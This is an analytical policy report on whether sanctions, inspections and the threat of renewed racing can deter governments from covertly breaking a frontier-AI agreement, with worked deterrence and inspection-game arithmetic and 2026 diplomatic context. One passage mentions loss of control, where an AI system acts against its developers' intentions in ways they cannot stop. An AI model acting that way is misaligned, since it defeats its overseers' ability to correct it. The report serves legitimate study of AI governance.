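# Can penalties deter cheating on an AI agreement when the prize is decisive strategic advantage?

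## What the question is and the terms it needs

A government that signed an international agreement to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, could comply or run a covert project, meaning AI development that the agreement forbids and the government hides. Compared with complying, the cheater gains if the project succeeds and loses if the other parties catch it in time. This report calls the gain the prize and the loss the penalty. Deterrence works when the risk of the penalty makes compliance look at least as good as cheating to the people who decide.

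Many agreements between states fit this scheme fairly easily. A country that breaks a fishing quota gains some fish, and its neighbours can threaten trade measures that cost more than the fish are worth. Frontier AI may not fit, because some writers on strategy expect the first state with sufficiently advanced AI to gain lasting dominance over the rest. Sanctions might seem tolerable next to a prize that large, and the winner might be too strong for anyone to punish afterwards. The question is whether any penalty that other states would actually impose can outweigh a perceived chance at lasting military or economic dominance.

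### What an agreement would restrict and how anyone would check

An AI agreement might cap the computation a developer may use to train one model, ban systems above some level of capability, or forbid developers to hand the design of new AI systems over to existing ones. Any of these rules would most likely be enforced through computing power, since frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and supply with electricity. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the chips to uranium, control of which let states enforce rules and negotiate treaties in the nuclear era. The paper is sceptical of voluntary pauses and supports chip tracking mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states, but a treaty could use the same methods.

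Checking compliance would probably start with those inputs. The parties could declare their data centres and chip inventories, compare them with shipment records, and require firmware that reports a chip's location. Inspectors could visit the declared sites while intelligence services looked for undeclared ones. Knowing what the chips are computing is harder, because the same hardware is also used for ordinary commerce. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the Columbia University political scientist Lonergan (2025) doubts that a state could define reliable indicators that a rival is nearing the crucial point in developing a superintelligent system. Without such indicators, inspectors might find a violation too late. Deterrence depends on timely detection, which means discovering cheating early enough for a response to stop the cheater from gaining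 the prize. The deterrence threshold is the lowest probability of timely detection at which complying is worth at least as much as cheating.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The largest version of the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead large enough for one actor to get its way against all rivals and keep that position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, in which the actor secures its preferred outcomes across every lever of power and holds that position indefinitely. The requirement that the advantage last excludes enormous but temporary leads, such as the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which ended after four years, in 1949.

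Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two sizes of military advantage that AI could give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could project power widely and subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. Their examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also upend the nuclear balance, leaving rivals subject to one state's will. Possible routes to it include sensors that reveal the position of nuclear submarines, AI systems that locate every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. More generally, they argue that superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up all later military innovation, so its sole owner could keep surprising its rivals.

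The advantage also has an economic side. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to turn capital into labour, so a country's strength would depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Patell and Guest mention that a small initial lead in AI could compound into a much larger one.

Only the strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense. Subnuclear dominance falls short of that, though a government might still think it well worth breaking a treaty for. The argument for either is speculative. It rests on candidate weapons and a comparison with the Conquistadors and the Aztecs, and neither shows that anyone could build the weapons or that the weapons would work together in a war.

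The most direct objection concerns nuclear retaliation. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state must reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it would accept. Finding most of the rival's submarines is not enough if the rest can destroy several cities. Patell and Guest point out that a set of demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once, and they think it far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage will be possible. They take their definition of the term from a forthcoming work by Coates, who thinks sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to yield such an advantage.

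Lonergan sees a great deal of hype in claims about AI and deterrence, especially from people in the AI sector. She follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in treating AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a nuclear weapon. Such a technology gives an army nothing until the army has worked it into its equipment and procedures, and she objects to the assumption that adoption will inevitably accompany development. She also cites Edward Geist, who argues that AI may strengthen military deception and so act as a "fog of war machine". The implications of such a machine are disputed. Geist argues that the fog would protect nuclear deterrence because an attacker could not be sure of finding its targets, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues list the machine among possible superweapons because it would undermine a rival's awareness of its situation.

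Some of these doubts are stronger than others. Lonergan limits her essay to existing technology, though she says many of her propositions could apply to later systems, so it works better as a warning against large claims about present military AI than as a refutation of claims about superintelligence. The retaliation argument is a direct objection to the strong claim. Her point about adoption also seems to hold for more advanced systems, and it may be a greater obstacle for a covert project, which would have to turn its AI into usable power without being detected. On balance, a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed rival looks doubtful, but nobody has shown it to be impossible.

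The technical truth, though, affects deterrence only through what leaders believe about it. A leader who wrongly thinks the prize is real will weigh it as if it were. Lonergan writes that the effectiveness of a deterrent threat is "in the eye of the beholder". She infers that if governments generally agree that some AI capability would bring an enormous advantage, there may be no effective tool for dissuading them from developing it.

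Patell and Guest make the same point about fear when they discuss how the United States could reassure its rivals. They observe that rivals may be unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one against them. The rivals may also expect to catch up later. A government thinking of cheating would have similar uncertainties. It could doubt that the prize exists, that its own hidden project would reach it, or that the lead would last, and each doubt makes a given penalty a stronger deterrent.

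Fear of a rival makes cheating more attractive, even to leaders with no wish to dominate anyone. Patell and Guest call it "trampling" when a state with a decisive strategic advantage destroys another country's sovereignty. A government that suspects its rival of cheating weighs a covert project against the chance of being trampled, rather than against quiet compliance in a stable world, so having its own system seems more valuable. Private companies can also arouse such suspicions. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao on Chinese military researchers, who treated the Go-playing system of British-based DeepMind as evidence of American state power.

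### Punishment and denial

A state can try to deter cheating in two ways. Deterrence by punishment is a threat to harm the cheater, whatever else it gains, for example through economic sanctions. Deterrence by denial is a threat to make the cheating fail, so that there is little point in starting. Inspectors might find a covert project early, for instance, and its supply of chips would then be cut. Some responses do both. The preventive sabotage of a rival's AI project that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would stop the project and also destroy expensive equipment.

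The distinction between punishment and denial matters more than usual when the prize is decisive. Punishment leaves the prize intact, so the threatened penalty has to grow with the prize. Denial tries to stop the cheater from getting the prize, so it does not require a punishment as large as world dominance. It does not fully solve the problem, because even a small chance that denial fails leaves the cheater some chance at an enormous prize.

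The timing of a penalty can also weaken it. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem" that affects promises by a state on its way to powerful AI. A penalty that looks heavy to the state today may look trivial once AI has multiplied its wealth and freed it from most outside constraints. Damage to its reputation may not restrain it either, since states usually hold each other to account through repeated dealings, which require that the others can still respond later. Patell and Guest are writing about American promises of restraint, but the same reasoning applies to a cheater, which may be able to ignore a penalty that arrives after its covert project has succeeded.

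Lonergan summarises what the economist Thomas Schelling thought a deterrent threat needs, and his requirements apply readily to an AI agreement. The threat must be clear, which means that the parties have to agree on what a violation is. It must change what the target expects to gain or lose by cheating, which requires knowing what the target values. It must be credible, which means that the other side would still choose to impose the penalty after finding the cheating, when the harm to its own trade or the risk of war is real. Finally, it must include reassurance that compliance will avoid the penalty. A government that expects the same sanctions whether it complies or not has nothing to lose by cheating, because the penalty is how much worse off it is when caught than when it complies.

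Reversion to racing is a penalty that needs hardly any organising. The agreement ends and all parties return to unrestricted development. The cheater loses the benefits of the agreement, but so do the punishers, who presumably signed because they feared the race. They may have feared, among other things, loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in a way they cannot stop. A covert project could also end in loss of control, which would harm the cheater without anyone having decided to punish it.

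How well any of these threats works depends partly on the certainty and severity of punishment, meaning how likely and how heavy it is. It also depends on the leader's time horizon, or how far ahead he or she weighs gains and losses. A leader who thinks mainly about the next two years may care little about dominance that would take ten years to build, or about sanctions that would take ten years to hurt.

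### The diplomatic position in December 2026

All of this is preparation for an agreement that the two leading AI powers have not yet made. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, and each "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. No foreign government is a party to the accord, and these measures concern how companies supervise their models and do not limit how capable the models may become.

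Washington and Beijing held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

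The next exchange was due by November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the 27th of the month as the confirmed date, but it does not show that the meeting took place. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two sides might agree to notify each other of incidents but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive AI governance.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination to keep the technology under human control. China's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent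 announced one substantive point, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That rule would limit how the two countries use AI but not what they develop. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor it.

None of these arrangements sets a binding limit on frontier AI or commits either government to anything on AI development that it could secretly break. Some of the obvious penalties are already in use. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Restrictions that apply with or without an agreement cannot serve as a threat against breaking one unless Washington first offers to lift them in return for compliance.

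VOA quoted Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, as saying that the United States has an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, leaders in both countries could see a reason to cheat on a future agreement, the Americans to keep their lead and the Chinese to overtake them.

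## How large a penalty must be to outweigh the prize

The usual way of weighing a penalty against a gain comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, assumes that people break the law when they expect more from doing so than from anything else they could do with their time and resources. An offender in his model gains Y. With probability p the courts convict and impose a fine f. The offender keeps the gain either way, so the expected utility of the offence is

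p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U(x) is the utility of an amount x. A risk-neutral offender cares only about the average result, which is Y − pf. If obeying the law is worth zero, the offence stops paying once pf is at least as large as Y. With G as the prize, the fine must be at least G/p.

The required fine therefore grows as punishment becomes less likely. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) notes that a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters about as much as a certain loss of $100. Becker argued that because catching offenders uses up resources while a fine only transfers money, society does best, if offenders are risk-neutral, to let the probability of punishment (p) fall almost to zero and raise the fine (f) to match. An AI agreement designed this way would have hardly any inspectors and enormous sanctions, and it would depend entirely on the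 other parties' ability to punish a cheater afterwards.

### When discovery also takes away the prize

In Becker's formula, even a punishment that is certain fails to deter if the fine is smaller than the gain. A thief who keeps $100 and always pays a $10 fine is still $90 ahead. A covert AI project is different because rivals who find it early enough can stop it before the cheater wins the prize.

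Set the value of complying at zero. With probability q the other parties detect the project in time and the cheater loses L. Otherwise it gains G. Cheating is no better than complying when

(1 − q)G − qL ≤ 0, or q ≥ G/(G + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same rule for a state under an arms-control treaty, but expresses it using the chance of escaping detection. The state complies if that chance is below 1/(1 + d/b), where d is the gain from undetected cheating and b is the sanction.

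With a prize of 100 and a penalty of 10, Becker's offender always offends, while the would-be treaty cheater complies if timely detection is at least 91% likely. (Worked figures from here on are this report's own arithmetic, in arbitrary units, unless a source is named beside them.) The only difference is that the treaty cheater forfeits the prize if caught in time. The treaty cheater's condition for complying can be rearranged as q(G + L) ≥ G, which is Becker's condition with a fine of G + L. Losing the prize therefore works like an extra penalty that always equals the prize, and stopping the project is enough to impose it.

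The second form fits decisive strategic advantage because the winner could ignore any later penalty, so late discovery counts the same as no discovery. With a smaller prize, both forms partly apply, because a late penalty might still hurt a state with only subnuclear dominance, as Becker's fine would.

Arms-control theorists call this deadline the "critical time", which *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines as the longest interval within which inspectors must detect illegal activity if the agreement is to meet its objectives. Inspectors can estimate how long it takes to turn diverted nuclear material into a bomb, but nobody has a comparable estimate for a covert AI project. Lonergan's doubt about finding reliable indicators applies fully here.

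The longer a covert project runs, the more likely inspectors are to detect it. Stigler points out that if each offence carries a chance p of detection, the chance of being caught at least once over n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If each month of a covert project counts as one offence and carries an independent 10% risk, the total risk reaches 52% after seven months and 91% after 23. Assuming independence favours the inspectors, though, because a project that has stayed hidden for a year is probably hard to find, and its risk in the thirteenth month may be well below 10%.

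### The chance that the project works

So far an undetected project always wins the prize. A real one might run out of chips, or its AI might prove less useful in war than its sponsors hoped. Let s be the probability that an undetected project succeeds, and suppose that a failed one gains nothing. The expected gain from escaping detection is then sG, and complying is at least as good as cheating when

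q/(1 − q) ≥ sG/L

The left side is the odds of timely detection. Solving for the penalty gives L ≥ sG(1 − q)/q. The minimum penalty is therefore equal to the expected gain sG when the chance of timely detection is 50%, a ninth of sG when it is 90%, and nine times sG when it is 10%.

The deterrence threshold depends on s as much as it does on G:

| Prize G | Penalty L | Threshold if s = 1 | Threshold if s = 0.1 | Threshold if s = 0.01 |
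|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 91% | 50% | 9% |

In the first row, a government sure of success would cheat unless the other parties had a 91% chance of catching it in time, while a 9% chance would deter a government that gave its project only a 1% chance of success. If the head of a national AI programme is overconfident, inspections that would otherwise deter cheating could therefore fail to do so.

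A cheater also has some choice over s and q. A larger project is more likely to succeed but easier to detect, since it needs more chips and electricity. Suppose the prize is 100, the penalty is 10, and a large project has a 30% chance of success if undetected and an 80% chance of timely detection. Its expected value is 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 = −2, so it isn't worth starting. A small project with a 2% chance of success if undetected and a 10% chance of timely detection is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, so the government would start it. The penalty has to be large enough to deter the cheater's best option, which may be a small project that is unlikely to succeed but also unlikely to be detected.

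### Whether a large enough prize defeats every penalty

Skeptics of deterrence sometimes argue that no sanction could matter next to permanent dominance. They are right if the prize G grows without limit while the chance of success s and the penalty L stay fixed, because the threshold sG/(sG + L) then approaches 100%. With a prize of one million, a penalty of 10 and a 1% chance of success, the threshold is already 99.9%, a chance of detection that no inspectorate could promise.

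It is implausible, however, that a government values dominance without limit, because its leaders would then accept near-certain destruction for a minute chance of dominance. If a government would refuse a gamble with a 1% chance of dominance and a 99% chance of losing the country, it must value dominance at less than 99 times what it would lose with the country. This bound is loose, and most sanctions threaten far less than national survival, but it does mean the prize is finite.

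The claim can also fail if the chance of success is small enough, because sG is then modest even when G is huge. It can fail too if the penalty grows with the prize, as it might if the cheater would forfeit an agreement whose value rises with the stakes of the race. In the last row of the table, prize and penalty both grow tenfold and the thresholds don't change. The sceptics' conclusion follows for a government that puts an enormous value on the prize, is fairly confident of winning it, and faces a fixed penalty.

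### The most a cheater can be made to lose

Penalties tend to have an upper limit. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies people and firms who cannot pay for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because there is nothing more to take. In his example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can lose no more than $100 million. In his model, when the law makes injurers pay for any harm they cause, those with few enough assets take no care to prevent it.

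States rarely go bankrupt in this sense, but there is a limit to how much other countries can punish them. An embargo, for example, can at most cut off all of a country's trade. If the other parties can impose a loss of at most 10, the threshold for a sure prize of 100 is 91%, even if the treaty sets a penalty of 1,000. If they could impose the full penalty, the threshold would be 9%. The limit may be tighter for a state than for Shavell's utility, because a court can seize all of a company's assets, but no one can seize all of a nuclear power's.

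Some of the remedies Shavell considers have rough counterparts in an AI agreement. The law can extend liability to others who have assets and some control over the offender, such as a parent company. States could similarly threaten the cheater's chip suppliers with penalties. Criminal sanctions can deter people who have little money to lose, and an agreement could name officials who would face personal penalties. Shavell warns that such sanctions are costly to impose. It is also unclear who would arrest the officials of a state that was winning.

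Direct regulation of safety looks more promising. It requires precautions before anyone causes harm, so it does not depend on how much the offender can pay later. Limits on chips and data centres would work the same way. Shavell cautions that how well regulation works depends on the regulator's ability to design it. For covert AI, the regulator would also need to be able to tell whether the other side was following the rules.

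Shavell compares strict liability, under which injurers pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were, with a negligence rule, under which those who take due care pay nothing. The negligence rule gives a stronger incentive to take care, because meeting the standard removes all liability instead of only making it less likely. Shavell finds that it induces proper care from some injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. By analogy, when a treaty's penalties are capped, a rule that a government can be sure of satisfying deters more than a vague duty that leaves it at risk of punishment whatever it does.

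### Leaving a reason to stop

Stigler's work on enforcement shows why, even if penalties have a ceiling, the maximum should not apply to every breach. A thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal five thousand, and if minor assault is punished by death, an attacker has no reason to stop short of murder. Stigler argues that penalties must provide marginal deterrence, which means the expected penalty must rise with the size of the offence so that going further never brings a net gain.

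Suppose a government could exceed a computation limit slightly, for an expected gain of 2, or run a full covert project, for an expected gain of 10. Detection in time is 60% likely in either case. If both carry a penalty of 10, the small breach has an expected value of −5.2 and the full project −2. Complying is better than either, but a government that has already decided to break the rules does better to run the full project. If the penalty for the small breach is 3 instead, its expected value rises to −1, making it a better choice than the full project.

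The gentler penalty raises the detection threshold for the small breach from 17% to 40%, so inspectors must watch minor violations more closely. Stigler, by contrast, expects the state to pursue large crimes more tenaciously. Inspectors of AI projects may catch large violations more often even without extra effort, because large projects are more visible.

Marginal deterrence also matters as a project goes on. In the 23-month project with a 10% monthly risk of detection, the sponsors face a 91% chance at the start that someone will stop them. If they reach the last month undetected, they face only a 10% chance, and the prize is close. A penalty that would have kept them from starting may no longer persuade them to quit. The parties could promise a lighter penalty to a government that stops and discloses its project, but if that penalty is too light, governments will have less reason not to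 start one.

### When the inspectors also choose

The probability of detection depends partly on how hard inspectors decide to look, which a government deciding whether to cheat tries to guess, but all these calculations take that probability as given. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, describe the aim as an inspection scheme that ideally induces legal behaviour, assuming that any violator acts strategically. The subject began with arms control. In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) asked how to spread a limited number of inspections over a fixed period or a series of events, such as seismic tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

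An example shows how the inspector's choice of whether to inspect interacts with the government's choice of whether to cheat. Inspecting lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and always finds cheating in time. Cheating lowers the inspector's payoff by 5 if discovered, since the agreement has still suffered, and by 25 if missed. The government expects to gain 10 from undetected cheating (a 10% chance of a prize worth 100) and loses 10 if the inspector finds it. Each cell gives the inspector's payoff first and the government's second.

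| | Government complies | Government cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1, 0 | −6, −10 |
| Inspector stays home | 0, 0 | −25, 10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the government always complies, the inspector saves money by not inspecting, and then the government wants to cheat. If the government always cheats, the inspector wants to inspect, and then the government wants to comply. In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can gain by changing alone, both choose at random.

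Each side's probability must leave the other indifferent between its two options. The government is indifferent between cheating and complying when the inspection rate x satisfies 10(1 − x) − 10x = 0, so x is 50%. The inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the cheating rate v satisfies −(1 − v) − 6v = −25v, so v is 5%. The inspection rate is the familiar threshold, the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. The cheating rate is the inspector's loss from carrying out an inspection divided by the damage prevented by discovering a violation, or 1/20.

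Raising the penalty from 10 to 90 lowers the inspection rate needed from 50% to 10%, but the government still cheats 5% of the time because the penalty doesn't affect the inspector's payoffs. Doubling the cost of an inspection, by contrast, doubles the cheating rate to 10%.

The result depends on who receives the penalty. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on public transport, the transport authority collects the fines, so a larger fine reduces fare-dodging. As a rough test, Avenhaus compares the model with figures for Munich, which approximately fit the predicted rate of checks. In equilibrium the fines should also have covered the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare-dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors. People can depart from the equilibrium even in a game they play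 every day, and states would play the treaty version much less often.

An inspector can do better by announcing an inspection rate in advance and committing to carry it out with a verifiable random device. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) calls this "inspector leadership" and builds on an idea that Michael Maschler published in 1966. In the example, announcing a rate of 50%, or slightly more, leads the government to comply every time and reduces the inspector's expected loss from 1.25 to 0.5. The commitment must be binding, because an inspector who expects compliance would rather save the cost of inspecting. An AI agreement could provide some of this commitment by writing the inspection schedule into the treaty and funding it in advance.

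False accusations by inspectors also raise the detection probability needed to deter cheating. Avenhaus shows that a government compares the expected result of cheating with the loss it expects from false alarms if it complies. If a government would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 10 if caught, the required detection probability is 50%. It rises to 52.5% if a compliant government has a 10% chance of a false alarm and would lose 5 from one. The increase is small here but grows with the false-alarm rate and the loss from each false alarm.

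Dresher's problem, in which the number of inspections is fixed, is harder because the inspected state can count them. In von Stengel's version with three periods and one inspection, a state planning a single violation can wait to see whether the inspector comes, then cheat safely afterward. If the penalty equals the reward, the inspector should inspect in the last period half the time and in each earlier period a quarter of the time. The violation is then worth half the reward on average. A penalty ten times the reward cuts that to about 15%, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. Even when the inspector commits to an announced strategy, the state complies only while inspections remain.

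Von Stengel also lets the rewards for violations differ, with the largest coming when a state has diverted enough nuclear material for a bomb. He proves that the inspector's best schedule is independent of missed violations only if the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake. This independence would help AI inspectors, who would not know how far a hidden project had got. But a ceiling on penalties makes proportional penalties impossible for the most valuable violations.

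Well-timed inspections can reduce the penalty needed to deter cheating. Avenhaus describes a model, developed with Morton Canty, in which a violator's gain grows steadily until the violation is detected, and a thorough inspection at the end of the year always detects it. Without an earlier inspection, the penalty must at least equal a full year's gain. One error-free inspection at mid-year halves the penalty needed. If the violator cannot observe when that inspection takes place, the required penalty falls further, to about 37% of a year's gain. The model may not fit a covert AI project well, since most of the project's gain could come at the end, when the system works. In that case, an inspection helps only if it takes place before then and detects the violation.

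## Models in which the penalty is a return to open racing

An inspection game takes the size of the sanction as given, but in practice someone has to impose it. A government that has been cheated can return to racing simply by deciding to restart its own frontier programme, without the continued cooperation from trading partners that an embargo requires. Open racing is therefore the default penalty, which a cheater should expect even if no other penalty is imposed.

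*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose responses to violations begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. It also describes a harder choice for world leaders, who weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. How well the threat of nullification deters cheating depends on how much worse the race is than the agreement, both for the cheater and for the government that would have to restart the race.

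### The payoffs in Gan's model

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when the threat of a return to racing can sustain a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Gan offers the result as a test for schemes such as Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. In the model, each government either pauses or advances, so each country has four possible payoffs.

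| Outcome for one country | Payoff | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause (cooperation) | C = (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival does not answer (breakout) | T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 3.2 |
| Both advance (contested race) | R = (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | S = (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.6 |

Y is the value a country puts on surviving, apart from any power it gains. Z is the additional value of strategic control, and χ is the share of that control the country would expect from a contested race. Advancing costs c and pausing costs d. A catastrophe that wipes out both Y and Z has probability p₀ if neither country advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do. Gan sets Y at 1, Z at 4, χ at one half, c at 0.8, d at 0.2, and p₀, p₁ and p₂ at 10%, 20% and 40%. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z, so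 the example illustrates how the parts of the problem fit together and is not an estimate of what any government wants.

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does, so both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5.

The penalty is the loss in moving from cooperation to a contested race, C − R = 1.5. The prize is the gain in moving from cooperation to an unanswered breakout, T − C = 0.7. The prize is much smaller than Z because a complying country already expects half of the control and a breakout has drawbacks and dangers. The deterrence threshold is therefore 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

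### From a finding to a restart

In Gan's model, inspectors uncover a secret advance at an average rate of m findings per month. A finding helps only if it comes within the response window w, after which a restart no longer recovers the injured country's position. The chance of timely detection is 1 − e^(−mw). With a window of 12 months, a 32% chance requires m to be about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average, which a fairly lax inspectorate could achieve.

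Once inspectors have found the breakout, the injured government can restart and get R, or keep waiting and get S. The threat is credible only if R is larger. Written out with the parts of the payoffs, that means

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y

The left side of the inequality is the control that the country recovers by racing, multiplied by its chance of surviving the race. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra danger to everything else the country values. In the example, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the injured government resumes racing. If the inequality failed, a cheater could expect no response, and even detecting every breakout on the first day would not deter cheating.

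Each country also has to gain more from cooperating than it loses to monitoring. Deterrence requires m to be at least ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w, which is 0.032 findings per month in the example. Each unit of m lowers each country's payoff by 27, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. An agreement is therefore possible, but it isn't guaranteed, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium. A government that expects its rival to cheat does best by cheating too, so suspicion alone could cause an agreement that meets both conditions to fail.

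The response window shrinks during the pause. The capability gap between the two countries stays fixed, but both keep accumulating chips, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. In Gan's simulation, the follower needs 12 months to catch the paused leader if it cheats at the start, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year and 5.7 months after two. Shorter windows require more frequent findings, and below 6.9 months the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. The agreement reaches that point in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. An agreement is also ruled out if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because it would catch up in 4.4 months even from six months behind.

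Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is a prize in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out a 36-month pause. But the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it restarts. The follower benefits from breaking out only if it can use its temporary lead before then, and such a lead would fall short of a decisive strategic advantage.

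### Deterring a breakout and surviving one

At a 32% threshold, a government that tries to break out anyway will succeed 68% of the time. Gan states explicitly that deterrence is a standard about incentives. It identifies when cheating stops being attractive to a government with these payoffs, but doesn't measure how safe the parties are if someone still cheats.

Making a breakout unlikely to succeed costs far more than deterring one. To hold the chance of success to 10% over a 12-month window, inspectors would need 0.19 findings per month, six times the rate that deters (this report's arithmetic from Gan's formula). At Gan's price, each country would pay about 5.2 for that rate but gain only 1.5 from cooperating. Even if both countries spent everything they were willing to spend, inspectors would catch only 49% of breakouts in time.

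A government that trusts its rival's judgement could accept this. But a single misjudgement by the rival, for example about its odds of staying hidden, would leave the agreement dependent on inspectors who will probably miss the breakout.

### What happens as the prize grows

Z stands for the value of control, so raising it is a direct way to test whether a large enough prize defeats this penalty. Gan does not carry out the test, and what follows is this report's own arithmetic. With every other number left as it is, the prize T − C equals 0.35Z − 0.7 and the penalty C − R equals 0.15Z + 0.9. The deterrence threshold is therefore

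(0.35Z − 0.7)/(0.5Z + 0.2)

| Value of control Z | Prize | Penalty | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 32% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 54% |
| 100 | 34.3 | 15.9 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 349.3 | 150.9 | 70% |

The threshold approaches 70% but never exceeds it, even if control becomes worth a million times as much as survival. With a fixed penalty it would approach 100%, but here a caught cheater's loss grows with the prize. A complying country expects half of the control, with a 10% risk of catastrophe. If its cheating restarts the race, it still expects half, but the risk of catastrophe rises to 40%. The more valuable control is, the more the country loses from that added risk. Without the catastrophe risk in the formulas, the penalty would not grow with the prize, and the threshold would approach 100%.

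A larger Z also makes the countries willing to pay more for inspection. When Z is 10, the shortest workable response window lengthens from 6.9 months to 8.7, and the agreement lasts a little under a year instead of nearly 19 months. When Z is 100, a window of about two months is enough, because the gain from cooperating far exceeds the cost of inspection. That last result is hard to believe because it requires inspectors to make ten or twenty times as many findings at the same cost per finding. A well-hidden project would probably not become easier to find just because the budget grew.

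The threat of renewed racing fails to deter cheating for some small prizes. Cheating becomes tempting once Z passes 2, but the injured government will not restart the race until Z passes about 2.7. Between those values, a government can cheat without being punished, because control is worth too little to justify another race.

The 70% ceiling applies only to a country that expects half of the control. A country that expects a tenth, both under the agreement and in a race, has little to lose when the agreement ends, so its threshold approaches 96%. Gan finds a similar effect among closer rivals. If the leader expects 60% of control in a contested race, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement lasts 2.9 months instead of 18.9.

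### A state that expects to win the race

Gan finds that the weaker country is more tempted to cheat, although one would expect a strong country to be less deterred by the threat of a race that it thinks it would win. The result comes from the assumption that the pause freezes the gap between the countries. The leader therefore keeps the same expected share of control under the agreement as it would have in a race, so it has a good deal to lose.

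Suppose instead that an agreement promises the two sides equal influence over advanced AI, and that the leader would expect 90% of the control in a race. With Z at 10, the leader values the agreement and the contested race equally, at 5.2, so it loses nothing by getting caught. The follower's threat to restart the race is also not credible, because a country that expects only 10% of the control would rather wait. Even with Z at Gan's original value of 4, the injured country must expect more than a third of the control before it would prefer to restart.

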